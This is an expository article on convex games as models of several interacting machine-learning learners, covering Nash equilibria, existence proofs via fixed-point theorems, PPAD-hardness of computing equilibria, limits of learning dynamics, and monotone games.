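# Convex games as a model of interacting machine-learning systems

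## The model: agents that each minimise their own convex loss

A convex game is a mathematical model of several decision-makers, usually called agents or players. Each agent picks a point from a set of options and tries to minimise only its own loss, which depends on what all the agents pick. That loss is convex in the agent's own choice when the other agents' choices are held fixed. Economists often replace each loss with its negative, a payoff to maximise, and call the same model a concave game. Cooperative game theory uses "convex game" for an unrelated model of how coalitions divide a gain.

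Many machine-learning systems now contain several learners that train at the same time, each changing the conditions under which the others train. The standard theory of training covers one learner with one loss. Convex games keep enough of that theory's useful properties that one can calculate, sometimes by hand, where several learners can settle and how much they lose by acting separately.

### Agents, strategies and losses

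A game has n agents. Agent i chooses a strategy xᵢ, a list of real numbers, from its strategy set Xᵢ. The joint strategy x = (x₁, …, xₙ) collects everyone's choices, and x₋ᵢ stands for the choices of everyone except agent i. Agent i's loss ℓᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) is a single number that depends on the whole joint strategy. The game is convex if two conditions hold for every agent:

- The set Xᵢ is closed and convex, so it includes its own boundary and the straight line between any two of its points.
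- For every fixed x₋ᵢ, the loss is a convex function of xᵢ. For any strategies y and z in Xᵢ and any t between 0 and 1, ℓᵢ(ty + (1 − t)z, x₋ᵢ) ≤ t·ℓᵢ(y, x₋ᵢ) + (1 − t)·ℓᵢ(z, x₋ᵢ).

The losses here are all differentiable. *Adaptive Learning in Continuous Games* (Hsieh, Antonakopoulos and Mertikopoulos, 2021) also assumes that the gradient of each loss changes at a bounded rate, because it studies learning algorithms that follow gradients.

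In machine learning, a strategy can be a model's parameters, with the training error as the loss, or it can be a prediction. Squared error is convex in the prediction even when it is not convex in the weights of the neural network that produced it, so whether a system fits the convex-game model can depend on what is counted as the strategy. In a market, the strategy may be a price or a quantity. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning of Nash Equilibria in Risk-Averse Games*, test their algorithm on Cournot competition, where each firm chooses how much to produce and the price depends on the total. *Actively Learning to Coordinate in Convex Games via Approximate Correlated Equilibrium* (2025) also covers agents that each solve a shortest-path problem, a control problem or a Markov decision process (the usual model of step-by-step decisions under chance), provided each agent's cost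 is convex in its own decision.

For shares of a resource, Hsieh and colleagues give the example of a Kelly auction. With a single resource it works as follows. The seller has q units of something divisible, such as computing time. Bidder i offers xᵢ and receives q·xᵢ/(c + x₁ + … + xₙ) units, where c is a fixed barrier to entry. If each unit is worth gᵢ to that bidder, the loss is the bid minus the value received:

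ℓᵢ = xᵢ − gᵢ·q·xᵢ/(c + x₁ + … + xₙ)

When agents bid for shares of a resource, each extra coin buys less of it than the last, so each agent's loss is convex in its own bid. Finite games such as rock-paper-scissors also fit the model if players can randomise. A strategy is then a probability distribution over moves, and a player's expected loss is linear, and therefore convex, in their own distribution.

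### Two learners, best responses and Nash equilibrium

A very small game is enough to show most of what can happen. Two learners each have one parameter, which can take any value in [−2, 2], and their losses are

ℓ₁ = ½(x₁ − 1)² + a·x₁x₂

ℓ₂ = ½(x₂ − 1)² + b·x₁x₂

The number a measures how strongly learner 2's parameter affects learner 1's loss, and b measures the effect in the other direction. If a were zero, learner 1 would set x₁ = 1 and have zero loss. When a and x₂ are both positive, the product term penalises a large x₁, so learner 1 does better with x₁ somewhat below 1.

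With x₂ fixed, the slope of ℓ₁ in x₁ is x₁ − 1 + a·x₂, which is zero at x₁ = 1 − a·x₂. This is learner 1's best response, the choice that minimises its loss given learner 2's choice. Similarly, learner 2's best response is x₂ = 1 − b·x₁. If either formula gives a value outside [−2, 2], the best response is the nearest endpoint, but this cannot happen when a and b are between −½ and ½.

A Nash equilibrium is a joint strategy x⋆ in which every agent is already playing a best response:

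ℓᵢ(xᵢ⋆, x₋ᵢ⋆) ≤ ℓᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ⋆) for every xᵢ in Xᵢ and every agent i

This condition means that no agent can lower its own loss by changing only its own variables. Two agents may still be able to lower their losses by changing their variables together.

Take a = b = ½. Putting one best response into the other gives x₁ = 1 − ½(1 − ½x₁) = ½ + ¼x₁, so x₁ = 2/3, and by symmetry x₂ = 2/3. Each learner's loss there is ½·(1/3)² + ½·(2/3)² = 1/18 + 4/18 = 5/18. For other values of a and b the two lines cross at

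x₁ = (1 − a)/(1 − ab) and x₂ = (1 − b)/(1 − ab)

as long as ab is not 1 and the crossing falls inside the square. With a = ½ and b = −½ the interests partly conflict: a positive x₂ hurts learner 1, while a positive x₁ helps learner 2. The equilibrium is (0.4, 1.2), with a loss of 0.42 for learner 1 and −0.22 for learner 2.

### Convex in one's own variables, and only there

Convexity in its own variables gives each agent an easy problem. Once the others are fixed, any local minimum is a global one, so an agent can recognise a best response from the slope at that point. Wang and colleagues state the equilibrium condition in this form:

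⟨∇ᵢℓᵢ(x⋆), xᵢ − xᵢ⋆⟩ ≥ 0 for every xᵢ in Xᵢ and every agent i

Here ∇ᵢ is the gradient in agent i's own variables and the brackets denote the inner product. The inequality means that no move open to agent i lowers its loss to first order. Convexity then guarantees that no larger move lowers it either. Without convexity, the inequality can hold even where agent i could lower its loss. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with ℓ₁ = x² + y² and ℓ₂ = −(x² + y²), where agent 1 controls x and agent 2 controls y. Each agent's gradient in its own variable is zero at the origin, but y = 0 maximises agent 2's loss.

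The definition does not require ℓᵢ to be jointly convex in all the variables, and in most games of interest it is not. In the two-learner example, the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ₁ has rows (1, a) and (a, 0). Its determinant is −a², so ℓ₁ curves downwards in some direction whenever a ≠ 0. A bidder's loss in the Kelly auction is convex in its own bid and concave in each rival's. Requiring joint convexity would exclude both of these games and rock-paper-scissors.

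If we don't require the losses to be jointly convex, we lose the guarantee that descent cannot stop at a bad point. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) give an example in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, where two agents have the same loss, xy, and each controls one variable. The loss is linear, and therefore convex, in each variable separately. The origin is a Nash equilibrium because when either variable is zero, changing the other does not affect the loss. But if one agent increases its variable while the other decreases its own, the loss falls without limit for both.

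### The joint gradient and the missing common objective

The joint gradient collects the slopes that the agents act on:

F(x) = (∇₁ℓ₁(x), …, ∇ₙℓₙ(x))

Agent i's block of F is the gradient of its loss with respect to its own variables, and it omits the effect of those variables on the other agents' losses. For the two learners, F(x) = (x₁ − 1 + a·x₂, x₂ − 1 + b·x₁). The separate equilibrium conditions combine into one, ⟨F(x⋆), x − x⋆⟩ ≥ 0 for every joint strategy x. At an equilibrium in the interior of the strategy sets, this reduces to F(x⋆) = 0.

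With a single agent, F is the gradient of its loss. A small enough step against it lowers the loss unless the gradient is already zero, so the loss curve shows whether training is making progress. With several agents, a step by agent 1 is guaranteed to lower ℓ₁ only if the others stay fixed, but they are updating too. Practitioners commonly treat the other agents as part of the environment and train each one as if it were alone. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that this is correct when the opponents are fixed but incorrect when all the agents are changing at once.

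A second example from Letcher and colleagues shows that there need not be a single function that falls whenever an agent lowers its own loss. Let ℓ₁ = xy and ℓ₂ = −xy, and start from (1, 1). Agent 1 moves x to −1, agent 2 moves y to −1, agent 1 returns x to 1, and agent 2 returns y to 1. Each move cuts the moving agent's loss from 1 to −1, yet after four moves the pair is back at (1, 1). No function can fall at every one of these moves, because it must have the same value at the end as at the start.

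There is a quick test for whether F itself is the gradient of one function: the cross-derivatives must match. In the two-learner example the first entry of F changes with x₂ at rate a, and the second changes with x₁ at rate b. A common function therefore exists when a = b, and for a = b = ½ it is

½(x₁ − 1)² + ½(x₂ − 1)² + ½x₁x₂

Games with such a function, called potential games, are the exception. Balduzzi and colleagues see "no reason" to expect one in general, and note that without a single objective there is no way to measure progress. The best-known case is the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network produces images and a second classifies images as real or generated. Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues observe in *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) that the two networks' losses are a poor guide to image quality.

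### Social cost, social optimum and Pareto optimality

Each agent minimises only its own loss, so judging an outcome for the whole group requires a separate measure. The social cost is the sum of the losses, C(x) = ℓ₁(x) + … + ℓₙ(x), and a social optimum is a joint strategy that minimises it. Pareto optimality is a weaker standard that avoids adding one agent's loss to another's. A joint strategy x is Pareto optimal if there is no x′ with ℓᵢ(x′) ≤ ℓᵢ(x) for every agent i and a strict inequality for at least one. Every social optimum is Pareto optimal, because a change that lowered one agent's loss without raising any other's would lower the sum.

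For the two learners with a = b = ½ the social cost depends only on the total s = x₁ + x₂:

C = ½(x₁ − 1)² + ½(x₂ − 1)² + x₁x₂ = ½(s − 1)² + ½

The sum of the two losses has a minimum of ½, attained at every point with s = 1. At the Nash equilibrium, (2/3, 2/3), s is 4/3 and the sum is 5/9. The equilibrium is also not Pareto optimal, because each learner's loss is 5/18 there but only ¼ at (½, ½). This inefficiency arises because F omits each learner's effect on the other's loss. At (2/3, 2/3), slightly reducing x₁ leaves ℓ₁ unchanged to first order but lowers ℓ₂ at a rate of b·x₂ = 1/3. The price of anarchy expresses such inefficiency as a ratio.

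However, a social optimum can be worse for some learners than the equilibrium. The point (1, 0) also has s = 1, but there learner 1 has no loss and learner 2 has a loss of ½, which is more than learner 2 has at the equilibrium. A social optimum can also be harder to find than any agent's best response, because the social cost, like the individual losses, need not be jointly convex. With a = b = 1, the social cost has two separate minima, at the opposite corners (2, −2) and (−2, 2), although each learner's loss is still a parabola in its own variable.

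### Origins

The equilibrium concept comes from *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950), which considers players who each have finitely many pure strategies and may randomise among them. In Nash's terms, one list of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first list is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium point is a list that counters itself, and Nash proved that every such game has one.

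Two years later Debreu, in *A social equilibrium existence theorem*, moved from probabilities to general convex sets of actions. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Debreu's social equilibrium existence theorem*, regard that step as a straightforward generalisation of Nash, whose randomised strategies met the new conditions automatically. They see the novelty in letting one agent's choices limit what is feasible for another, as wages and prices limit what a shopper can afford. The convex games defined above do not allow this, because each Xᵢ stays the same whatever the other agents do.

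Rosen (1965) defined the concave game in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* and used a differential equation to describe how each player's strategy changes when play is not at equilibrium. Rosen proved that play converges to a unique equilibrium from any starting point in games the paper calls strictly concave. Strict concavity here is a condition on the players' payoffs taken together, and it is related to what is now called monotonicity.

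Machine-learning researchers began studying the subject in earnest around 2018, largely because of GANs. Balduzzi and colleagues, and later Letcher and colleagues, studied "differentiable games", which keep the separate losses and the joint gradient but drop convexity because the players are mainly neural networks. Without convexity, a Nash equilibrium may not exist, so they look instead for points that are stable under small changes. Researchers have also continued to work on the convex case. In *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty*, Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) use Rosen's concave games to study how often learners with noisy feedback visit the neighbourhood of an equilibrium and how long they take to return after leaving it.

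## Why an equilibrium exists and why it can be hard to compute

The equilibrium of the two-learner example took two lines of algebra to find, but this is seldom possible in a game with thousands of variables. Under mild assumptions, a convex game always has an equilibrium, although it is not obvious that its best-response conditions have a common solution. The proof is short, but it does not give an efficient way to find the equilibrium, and there is good evidence that no method is efficient for every convex game.

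### From best responses to a fixed point

Besides the definition of a convex game, the proof assumes that every strategy set Xᵢ is non-empty and bounded, and that every loss is continuous in the joint strategy. A set that is closed and bounded is called compact. For a joint strategy x, let B(x) be the set of joint strategies y in which every yᵢ is a best response to x₋ᵢ. An equilibrium is a joint strategy x⋆ that belongs to B(x⋆).

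Kakutani's fixed-point theorem of 1941 covers maps that assign a set, not a single point, to each point of a compact convex set X. If each assigned set is a non-empty, convex and closed subset of X, and the map is upper semi-continuous (a form of continuity for sets), then some point belongs to its own assigned set. The best-response map B meets the conditions for the following reasons:

1. *Best responses exist.* A continuous loss reaches its minimum on a compact set. This step uses continuity and the closed, bounded strategy sets.
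2. *The best responses form a convex set.* Suppose y and z both give agent i the minimum loss m. Because Xᵢ is convex, the agent can also play ty + (1 − t)z. Because the loss is convex, that mixture costs at most tm + (1 − t)m = m, so it is a best response too.
3. *The map is upper semi-continuous.* Suppose the joint strategies x¹, x², … converge to x, and best responses y¹, y², … to them converge to y. At every stage k, agent i does at least as well with yᵏ as with any alternative z. Since the loss is continuous in everyone's variables, the same comparison holds in the limit, and y is a best response to x. The argument needs z to remain available throughout, which is true when Xᵢ does not depend on the other agents.

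Kakutani's theorem then gives a point x⋆ in B(x⋆), which is a Nash equilibrium. The third step is a case of Berge's maximum theorem, which is usually used with Kakutani's theorem in existence proofs, as Papadimitriou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Zampetakis (2022) note in *The Computational Complexity of Multi-player Concave Games and Kakutani Fixed Points*.

If each agent always has exactly one best response, as in the two-learner example, B is an ordinary continuous function and Brouwer's older theorem is enough. The set-valued version is useful when agents can be indifferent. Consider the earlier game with opposite losses, ℓ₁ = x₁x₂ and ℓ₂ = −x₁x₂, with both variables restricted to [−1, 1]. Agent 1's best response jumps from 1 when x₂ is negative to −1 when x₂ is positive. At x₂ = 0, every strategy is a best response, so the set of best responses is the whole interval [−1, 1], which connects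 the two values. The only equilibrium is (0, 0), where both agents are indifferent.

### Constraints that agents share

Rosen's existence theorem also covers agents that share a constraint, such as training jobs that draw on one memory budget. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour (2018), in *Learning Generalized Nash Equilibria in a Class of Convex Games*, mention electricity markets, where the physical network limits what participants can do together. Let S be a compact convex set of permitted joint strategies. Given the other agents' strategies x₋ᵢ, agent i may choose any yᵢ for which (yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) is in S. A generalized Nash equilibrium is a point in S at which no agent can gain by making a permitted change to its own strategy.

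The previous proof fails here because the learners' separate best responses can violate a joint constraint. Suppose that each of two learners minimizes ℓᵢ = ½(xᵢ − 1)², which is lowest at xᵢ = 1, but x₁ + x₂ may not exceed 1. Starting from (0, 0), either learner could move to 1 alone, but if both do, they arrive at (1, 1), which is outside S.

Rosen's solution was to combine all the individual problems into one function:

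φ(x, y) = ℓ₁(y₁, x₋₁) + … + ℓₙ(yₙ, x₋ₙ)

For fixed x, φ(x, y) is convex in y because each term contains only one agent's new choice and is convex in it. The three steps above therefore apply to the set of y in S that minimise φ(x, y), and Kakutani's theorem gives a point x⋆ that minimises φ(x⋆, y) over y in S. If agent i alone could lower its loss by a permitted change, that change would alter only the i-th term and so lower φ. This is impossible at a minimum, so x⋆ is an equilibrium.

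A shared constraint can produce many equilibria. In the budget example, every point (t, 1 − t) with t between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium, because neither learner can increase its parameter when the other has used the rest of the budget. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour focus on variational equilibria, which satisfy ⟨F(x⋆), x − x⋆⟩ ≥ 0 for every x in S and belong to a family that Rosen called normalized equilibria. The only variational equilibrium in the budget example is (½, ½). There, both learners have the same Lagrange multiplier on the budget constraint, meaning that a small increase in the budget would benefit each equally, whereas at the other equilibria their multipliers differ.

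### Failures without bounded sets or convex losses

Let ℓ₁ = ½(x₁ − x₂ − 1)² and ℓ₂ = ½(x₂ − x₁)². Each loss is a parabola in the learner's own variable, so each learner always has a best response. Learner 1's is to be one unit above learner 2, x₁ = x₂ + 1, and learner 2's is to match learner 1, x₂ = x₁. These equations cannot both hold, so the game has no equilibrium on the whole real line. If the learners repeatedly take turns playing their best responses, x₁ and x₂ increase without bound.

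If both variables must lie in [0, 10], the equilibrium is at (10, 10). Learner 1's best response would be 11, but the bound rules it out, and learner 2 already matches learner 1 exactly. With an upper limit of 100, the equilibrium would be (100, 100). Bounded sets guarantee that an equilibrium exists, but its position may depend entirely on the bound. If a designer clips parameters to a range for convenience, such an equilibrium would reveal little about the learners' objectives.

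The game ℓ₁ = −(x₁ − x₂)² and ℓ₂ = (x₁ − x₂)², with both variables in [−1, 1], is not convex. Agent 1's loss falls as x₁ and x₂ move apart, while agent 2's loss falls as they move together. At any equilibrium agent 2 would have to match agent 1, but agent 1 could then lower its loss by moving away, so there is no equilibrium in pure (non-random) strategies. The second step of the proof fails because, when x₂ = 0, agent 1's best responses are −1 and 1 but none of the points between them, whereas in the earlier example the points in between were also best responses.

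Glicksberg's theorem of 1952 still applies, because it requires only compact strategy sets and continuous losses. It guarantees an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where each agent chooses a probability distribution over its strategies. The proof extends Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to the infinite-dimensional space of distributions, where each agent's expected loss is linear in its own distribution even if the original loss is not convex. In this game, agent 1 playing −1 and 1 with probability ½ each and agent 2 playing 0 is an equilibrium. Agent 2's expected loss is 1 + x₂², which is smallest at x₂ = 0, and when agent 2 plays 0, both −1 and 1 are optimal for agent 1.

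Mixed strategies can be much more complicated than this. In some games on an interval, the only equilibrium uses the Cantor distribution, which spreads its probability over uncountably many points and gives no single point positive probability. A neural network trained in the usual way ends up with one set of weights, so a distribution over weights may not describe anything the system can do. This is partly why researchers have proposed other equilibrium notions for non-convex losses.

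### Search problems that always have a solution

Kakutani's theorem shows that an equilibrium exists but not how to find one. In complexity theory, an algorithm usually counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input. The best-known hard problems, those in the class NP, involve deciding whether a solution exists. Because an equilibrium always exists here, researchers classify the problem of finding one using another class, PPAD, which they define through a problem called End-of-a-Line.

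Two small computer circuits can describe a huge directed graph whose points are all the strings of n bits. One circuit takes a string and returns its successor, and the other returns its predecessor. An arrow runs from u to v if v is the successor of u and u is the predecessor of v. Each point therefore has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the graph consists of separate lines and loops. The all-zero string is an end of some line, and the task is to find any other end.

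Another end must exist, since a finite line has two. Anyone can check a proposed answer by running the circuits a few times. Following the line from the zero string leads to the other end, but the line may pass through an enormous number of strings. When n = 300, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ strings. PPAD contains every search problem that one can efficiently translate into End-of-a-Line and whose solutions are easy to check. A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD.

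A colouring argument connects fixed points to such lines. In two dimensions, suppose we divide a triangle into many small triangles and colour each corner with one of three colours, according to the direction in which the map would move it. A side of a small triangle is a door if its ends have the first two colours. A small triangle with all three colours has exactly one door, and any other has none or two. A walk that enters the big triangle through a door and continues through doors therefore never meets a fork, so it is a line of the kind just described. Sperner's lemma guarantees that, with suitable colours on the boundary, some line ends inside a three-coloured triangle. The map moves the corners of that triangle in conflicting directions. If the map is continuous and the triangles are small enough, it must barely move them, so an approximate fixed point is nearby.

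Papadimitriou and colleagues use a many-dimensional version of this argument to place concave games in PPAD. They look for ε-approximate equilibria, in which no agent can gain more than ε by deviating, because an exact equilibrium may need numbers that a computer cannot represent exactly. Their membership result covers general concave utilities whose rate of change is bounded, even if the gradients are not smooth, and it allows the agents to share a convex constraint. If a computer can test that constraint only approximately, the equilibrium may also violate it slightly.

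They also prove that the problem is PPAD-hard even when there are only two players, each variable lies in a fixed interval, and each utility is a polynomial of constant degree that is strongly concave in the player's own variables. The required accuracy can also be constant, so the difficulty does not come from requiring ever greater accuracy.

### Why strong convexity does not help

A loss is strongly convex in an agent's own variables if it curves upwards in them at no less than some fixed positive rate. In ordinary optimisation, such a loss has one minimum, and gradient descent reaches it quickly. The hardness proof shows why this advantage disappears in a game.

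Start with a continuous map M from the cube [0, 1]ⁿ to itself whose approximate fixed points are hard to find. Papadimitriou and colleagues choose one made from very simple parts. Each coordinate of M(x) is either the constant 1 or the difference between two coordinates of x, cut off below at 0. They replace the cut-off with a polynomial approximation, which makes M a polynomial map. Each player then controls a list of n numbers, and in terms of losses the game is

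ℓ₁ = ‖x₁ − M(x₂)‖² and ℓ₂ = ‖x₂ − x₁‖²

Player 1's best response is to compute M(x₂), and player 2's is to copy x₁, so neither has to search for it. Each loss also has the same curvature in every direction of the player's own variables. But at an equilibrium x₂ = x₁ = M(x₂), so x₂ is a fixed point of M. Similarly, if neither player can gain more than ε by changing its own choice, each player is within √ε of its best response, and x₂ is an approximate fixed point, within 2√ε of M(x₂).

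The game without an equilibrium on the real line has the same form, up to a factor of ½, with M(x₂) = x₂ + 1. In both games, strong convexity gives each agent a unique best response that is easy to compute, but it does not restrict how these responses compose. Any condition that makes equilibria easy to find must restrict the losses jointly, as the definition of monotone games does.

PPAD-hardness describes the worst case, so particular games can still be easy, as the two-learner example is. It also depends on the assumption that P, the class of efficiently solvable problems, does not contain all of PPAD. Nobody has proved this, but decades of work had produced no efficient algorithm when Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras took up the subject again in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (February 2026).

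### Whether learning could get there anyway

Economists have often defended the Nash equilibrium by arguing that real players will eventually reach it through learning, even if no computer could find it quickly. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) ask whether any fixed rule of behaviour leads to equilibrium in every game from every starting point.

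Each of their rules is a continuous function that maps the current joint strategy to the next one, with no randomness or memory. Every Nash equilibrium must be a fixed point of the rule. The players may be unselfish and may know each other's payoffs, so this class is much wider than that of uncoupled rules, in which each player knows only its own payoff. Hart and Mas-Colell had already shown that uncoupled learning can fail even in games with a single equilibrium.

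The paper's definition of convergence requires a continuous function V of the joint strategy that falls whenever play is not at an equilibrium. V must also have the same value at any two equilibria connected by a path of equilibria. Milionis and colleagues prove that no rule has such a function for the following game. Each cell gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
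|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Row 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

When the players can randomise, the equilibria of this game form a closed loop. The loop runs through the (row, column) pairs (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 3), (2, 2), (3, 2) and (3, 1), then back to (1, 1). Only one player changes its move between neighbouring pairs, and every mixture of that player's two moves is also an equilibrium.

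The proof is topological. A rule that converged in this sense would carry the whole strategy space into a thin tube around the loop while leaving the loop itself in place. The strategy space has no holes, so we can stretch a sheet across the loop. The rule would carry this sheet continuously into the tube without moving its edge. But any sheet that spans the loop must cross the hole in the middle, which lies outside the tube, so no such rule can exist.

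Biggar and colleagues point out that the theorem depends on two restrictive assumptions. First, the game is degenerate, meaning that ties between payoffs give some strategies more best responses than usual. For example, when the column player chooses column 2, all three rows give a payoff of exactly 0. Almost every small random change to the payoffs would remove such ties. Second, the definition of convergence is demanding, because V must treat a whole connected set of equilibria alike.

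Without these assumptions, the impossibility result no longer holds. Milionis and colleagues give a convergent rule for every non-degenerate game, which picks one equilibrium and moves all players straight towards it, at a speed that drops to zero at any equilibrium. The distance to that equilibrium serves as V, but following the rule requires already knowing the equilibrium.

An earlier version of the work, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), extends the theorem to approximate equilibria, with ε up to about 0.09 when payoffs range from 0 to 1. The extension holds for a set of games of positive measure, so it does not rely on exact ties. But it requires that play can come to rest or keep recurring at every approximate equilibrium, including those where a player could still gain almost ε. The theorem does not apply to randomised rules. Players who keep jumping to random joint strategies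 will eventually reach an approximate equilibrium, although this can take exponential time.

### The cost of a single step

Biggar and colleagues think the real obstacle is computational. They call a rule locally tractable if one can compute its next step efficiently at any joint strategy, though the number of steps may still be exponential. Their Impossibility Conjecture is that if every game has a locally tractable rule that converges to a Nash equilibrium, then P = PPAD.

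For the rule that moves straight toward one equilibrium, an efficient way to compute a single step would provably give an efficient way to compute an equilibrium. The direction of movement at a point defines a line through that point, and the target equilibrium lies somewhere on that line. Finding an equilibrium on a given line is easy because, in a two-player game, the equilibrium conditions reduce to quadratic inequalities in one unknown.

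They also study a more elaborate rule, which divides the strategy space into regions and draws play towards a different equilibrium in each. If its steps could be computed efficiently, a randomised algorithm could efficiently solve every problem in NP. If any convergent rule came with an efficiently computable V, an equilibrium could be found by repeatedly improving a score. PPAD would then collapse to a smaller class, CLS, which most complexity theorists think is unlikely.

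The general conjecture is open, and Biggar and colleagues explain why it may remain so. The usual kind of proof would assume that a good rule exists, query it at a modest number of points and use the answers to find an equilibrium. They imagine an adversary who answers each query with a tiny step of a standard learning rule, which the questioner could have computed alone. The adversary can then construct a convergent rule that matches all those answers and heads straight for an equilibrium everywhere outside tiny balls around the queried points. Unless P = PPAD, the answers are therefore not enough to find an equilibrium efficiently, and a proof would have to examine how the rule computes them.

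The conjecture concerns finite games, which are convex games once players can randomise. An update rule that worked for every convex game would therefore also work for finite games. If the conjecture is right and P ≠ PPAD, no update rule whose steps are easy to compute converges to equilibrium in every convex game. Such a rule could still exist for particular classes of game.

### Lower bounds and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

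Some results on equilibria relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which turned out to be false. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-part clauses has a satisfying assignment. It states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows like 2ᶜⁿ on formulas with n variables. *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) refutes ETH with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. OpenAI announced a refutation the same month.

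The PPAD-completeness of convex games does not depend on ETH, and neither do the older NP-hardness results, such as the one for deciding whether a game has more than one equilibrium. A running time whose exponent grows more slowly than n can still be far from polynomial.

The lower bounds that did use ETH concern two-player games with N moves per player and a constant ε. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed in 2003 that such games always have an ε-approximate equilibrium in which each player randomises evenly over a list of moves whose length is proportional to log N. Trying all the lists takes about N^(log N) steps, which is more than polynomial but much less than exponential. The lower bounds were meant to show that no method is much faster.

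For the best equilibrium, meaning an approximate one with nearly the highest total payoff, Braverman, Ko and Weinstein gave such a bound in *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium in n^o(log n)-time breaks the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2015). They translate a formula with n variables into a game whose size is roughly 2 to the power √n. The translation is still valid, but what it implies is now weaker:

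- A polynomial-time algorithm for the best approximate equilibrium would still solve 3-SAT in time of roughly 2 to the power √n. The refutation of ETH does not by itself provide an algorithm that fast, so one can keep this lower bound by assuming that none exists.
- The sharper claim, that nothing much faster than N^(log N) is possible, needed ETH or something very close to it, and has lost that support.

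Hazan and Krauthgamer had earlier linked the same problem to finding a hidden clique in a random graph. That evidence depends on a separate assumption, which the refutation does not directly affect.

Rubinstein's *Settling the Complexity of Computing Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2016) covers the problem of finding any approximate equilibrium, good or bad. It assumes a version of ETH for PPAD, under which solving End-of-a-Line takes time with an exponent nearly proportional to the size of the circuits. This hypothesis differs from the original ETH but is not independent of it. One can express "this string is another end of a line" as a 3-SAT formula of size proportional to the circuits, so a faster 3-SAT algorithm would also speed up End-of-a-Line. If the original ETH were false, the exponent for End-of-a-Line could not be strictly proportional to circuit size. Rubinstein assumes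 only a nearly proportional exponent, so faster 3-SAT algorithms would contradict the assumption only if they reduced the exponent by more than "nearly" allows.

None of this makes equilibria easier to compute in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that the better of the two algorithms in OpenAI's paper is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

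## When the equilibrium is unique: monotone and potential games

A game can have several equilibria even when each loss is strongly convex in its own agent's variables. Monotonicity restricts how all the agents' gradients change together, and its strong form allows only one equilibrium. A potential function instead gives the agents a common function to descend, but there may still be several equilibria.

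### Equilibrium as a variational inequality

Let X be the set of all joint strategies. A joint strategy x⋆ is a Nash equilibrium exactly when

⟨F(x⋆), x − x⋆⟩ ≥ 0 for every x in X

Mathematicians call this a variational inequality. With one agent, F is the gradient of a convex loss, and the inequality is the usual condition for a minimum over a convex set. Sakos (2025) notes in *Lecture 16—Foundations of Variational Inequalities* that every equilibrium satisfies the inequality even if the losses are not convex. Convexity is needed only for the converse, that every solution of the inequality is an equilibrium.

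A game is monotone if ⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ ≥ 0 for all x and y in X, and strongly monotone if the left side is at least μ‖x − y‖² for some μ > 0. Suppose a strongly monotone game had two equilibria, x⋆ and y⋆. Putting y⋆ into the inequality for x⋆, and x⋆ into the one for y⋆, gives

⟨F(x⋆), y⋆ − x⋆⟩ ≥ 0 and ⟨F(y⋆), x⋆ − y⋆⟩ ≥ 0

Adding these gives ⟨F(x⋆) − F(y⋆), x⋆ − y⋆⟩ ≤ 0. Strong monotonicity makes the left side at least μ‖x⋆ − y⋆‖², so x⋆ = y⋆. Strict monotonicity, which means that ⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ > 0 whenever x ≠ y, is enough for uniqueness.

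The constant μ also measures how robust the equilibrium is to changes in the losses. If a change alters F by at most δ at every point, nearly the same argument shows that the equilibrium moves by at most δ/μ. Strong monotonicity also ensures that play converges to the equilibrium if every agent uses gradient descent with suitable step sizes, as Jordan, Lin and Zhou (2023) explain in *Adaptive, Doubly Optimal No-Regret Learning in Strongly Monotone and Exp-Concave Games*.

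Monotonicity alone guarantees neither that an equilibrium exists nor that it is unique. Consider the earlier game, in which learner 1 tries to stay one unit above learner 2 while learner 2 tries to match it. With d = x − y, the inner product ⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ equals (d₁ − d₂)². This is never negative, so the game is monotone, but it is zero whenever d₁ = d₂. The game has no equilibrium when both learners can choose any real number. When a monotone game does have equilibria, they form a convex set, because x⋆ is an equilibrium exactly when ⟨F(x), x − x⋆⟩ ≥ 0 for every x. These conditions are linear in x⋆, so if two points satisfy them, every point between them does too. A monotone game can therefore have a line of equilibria, but not two isolated ones.

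### A test on the Jacobian

The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of F. Its diagonal blocks contain the curvature of each agent's loss in that agent's own variables, and its other blocks contain the rates at which each agent's gradient changes with the other agents' strategies. J is the sum of a symmetric part S = ½(J + Jᵀ) and an antisymmetric part A = ½(J − Jᵀ). With d = x − y, the inner product in the definition of monotonicity is the average of dᵀJd along the line segment from y to x. Since dᵀAd is always zero, this average depends only on S. If every eigenvalue of S is at least μ > 0 at every joint strategy, the game is strongly monotone with constant μ.

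For the two learners, J has rows (1, a) and (b, 1), and the eigenvalues of S are 1 ± ½(a + b), which are both positive exactly when |a + b| < 2. μ is ½ when a = b = ½, and it is 1 when a = ½ and b = −½, because a and b then cancel in S.

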